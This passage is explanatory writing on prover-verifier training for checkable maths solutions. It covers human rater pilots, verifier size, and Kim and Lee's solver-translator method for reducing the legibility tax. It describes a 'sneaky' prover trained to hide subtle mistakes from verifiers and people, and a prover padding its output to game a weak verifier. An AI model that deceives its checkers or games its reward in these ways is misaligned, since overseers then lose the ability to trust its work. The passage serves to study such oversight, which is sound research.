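The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge as their mistakes went from several obvious ones to a single subtle one. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way. The pilot also included a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover only maximised the verifier's score, and people didn't become significantly better at judging that prover's solutions.

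The verifier also has to be a suitable size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with sentences such as "Let us help better comprehend about some concepts," so a verifier that is too weak can bring back the padding. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round.

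Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for a model that produces checkable solutions and 80% for one trained only to be right. They reduce this loss of accuracy, known as the legibility tax, by using two models, a solver and a translator. They train the solver only for correct answers. The translator then rewrites each solution in a form that a smaller verifier can check, while keeping the solver's final answer.

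In their test on school maths, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, compared with 56.9% for the translated solutions and 22.3% for their version of the older method. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its solutions generally became shorter and more structured from round to round, although the reward had no term for length. The older method may have done worse partly because its prover could not reason privately before writing its solution.

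Both experiments used school maths problems with known answers, which the verifier could reliably learn from. Advice about a parking fine has no such answer key, and Kirchner and colleagues can only hope that models trained to write checkable solutions in maths will also give checkable advice.

Kim and Lee did not run a test with people. Their translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was for 43% of the problems. A clear layout could help readers find those mistakes, or it could make the wrong answers look more trustworthy.
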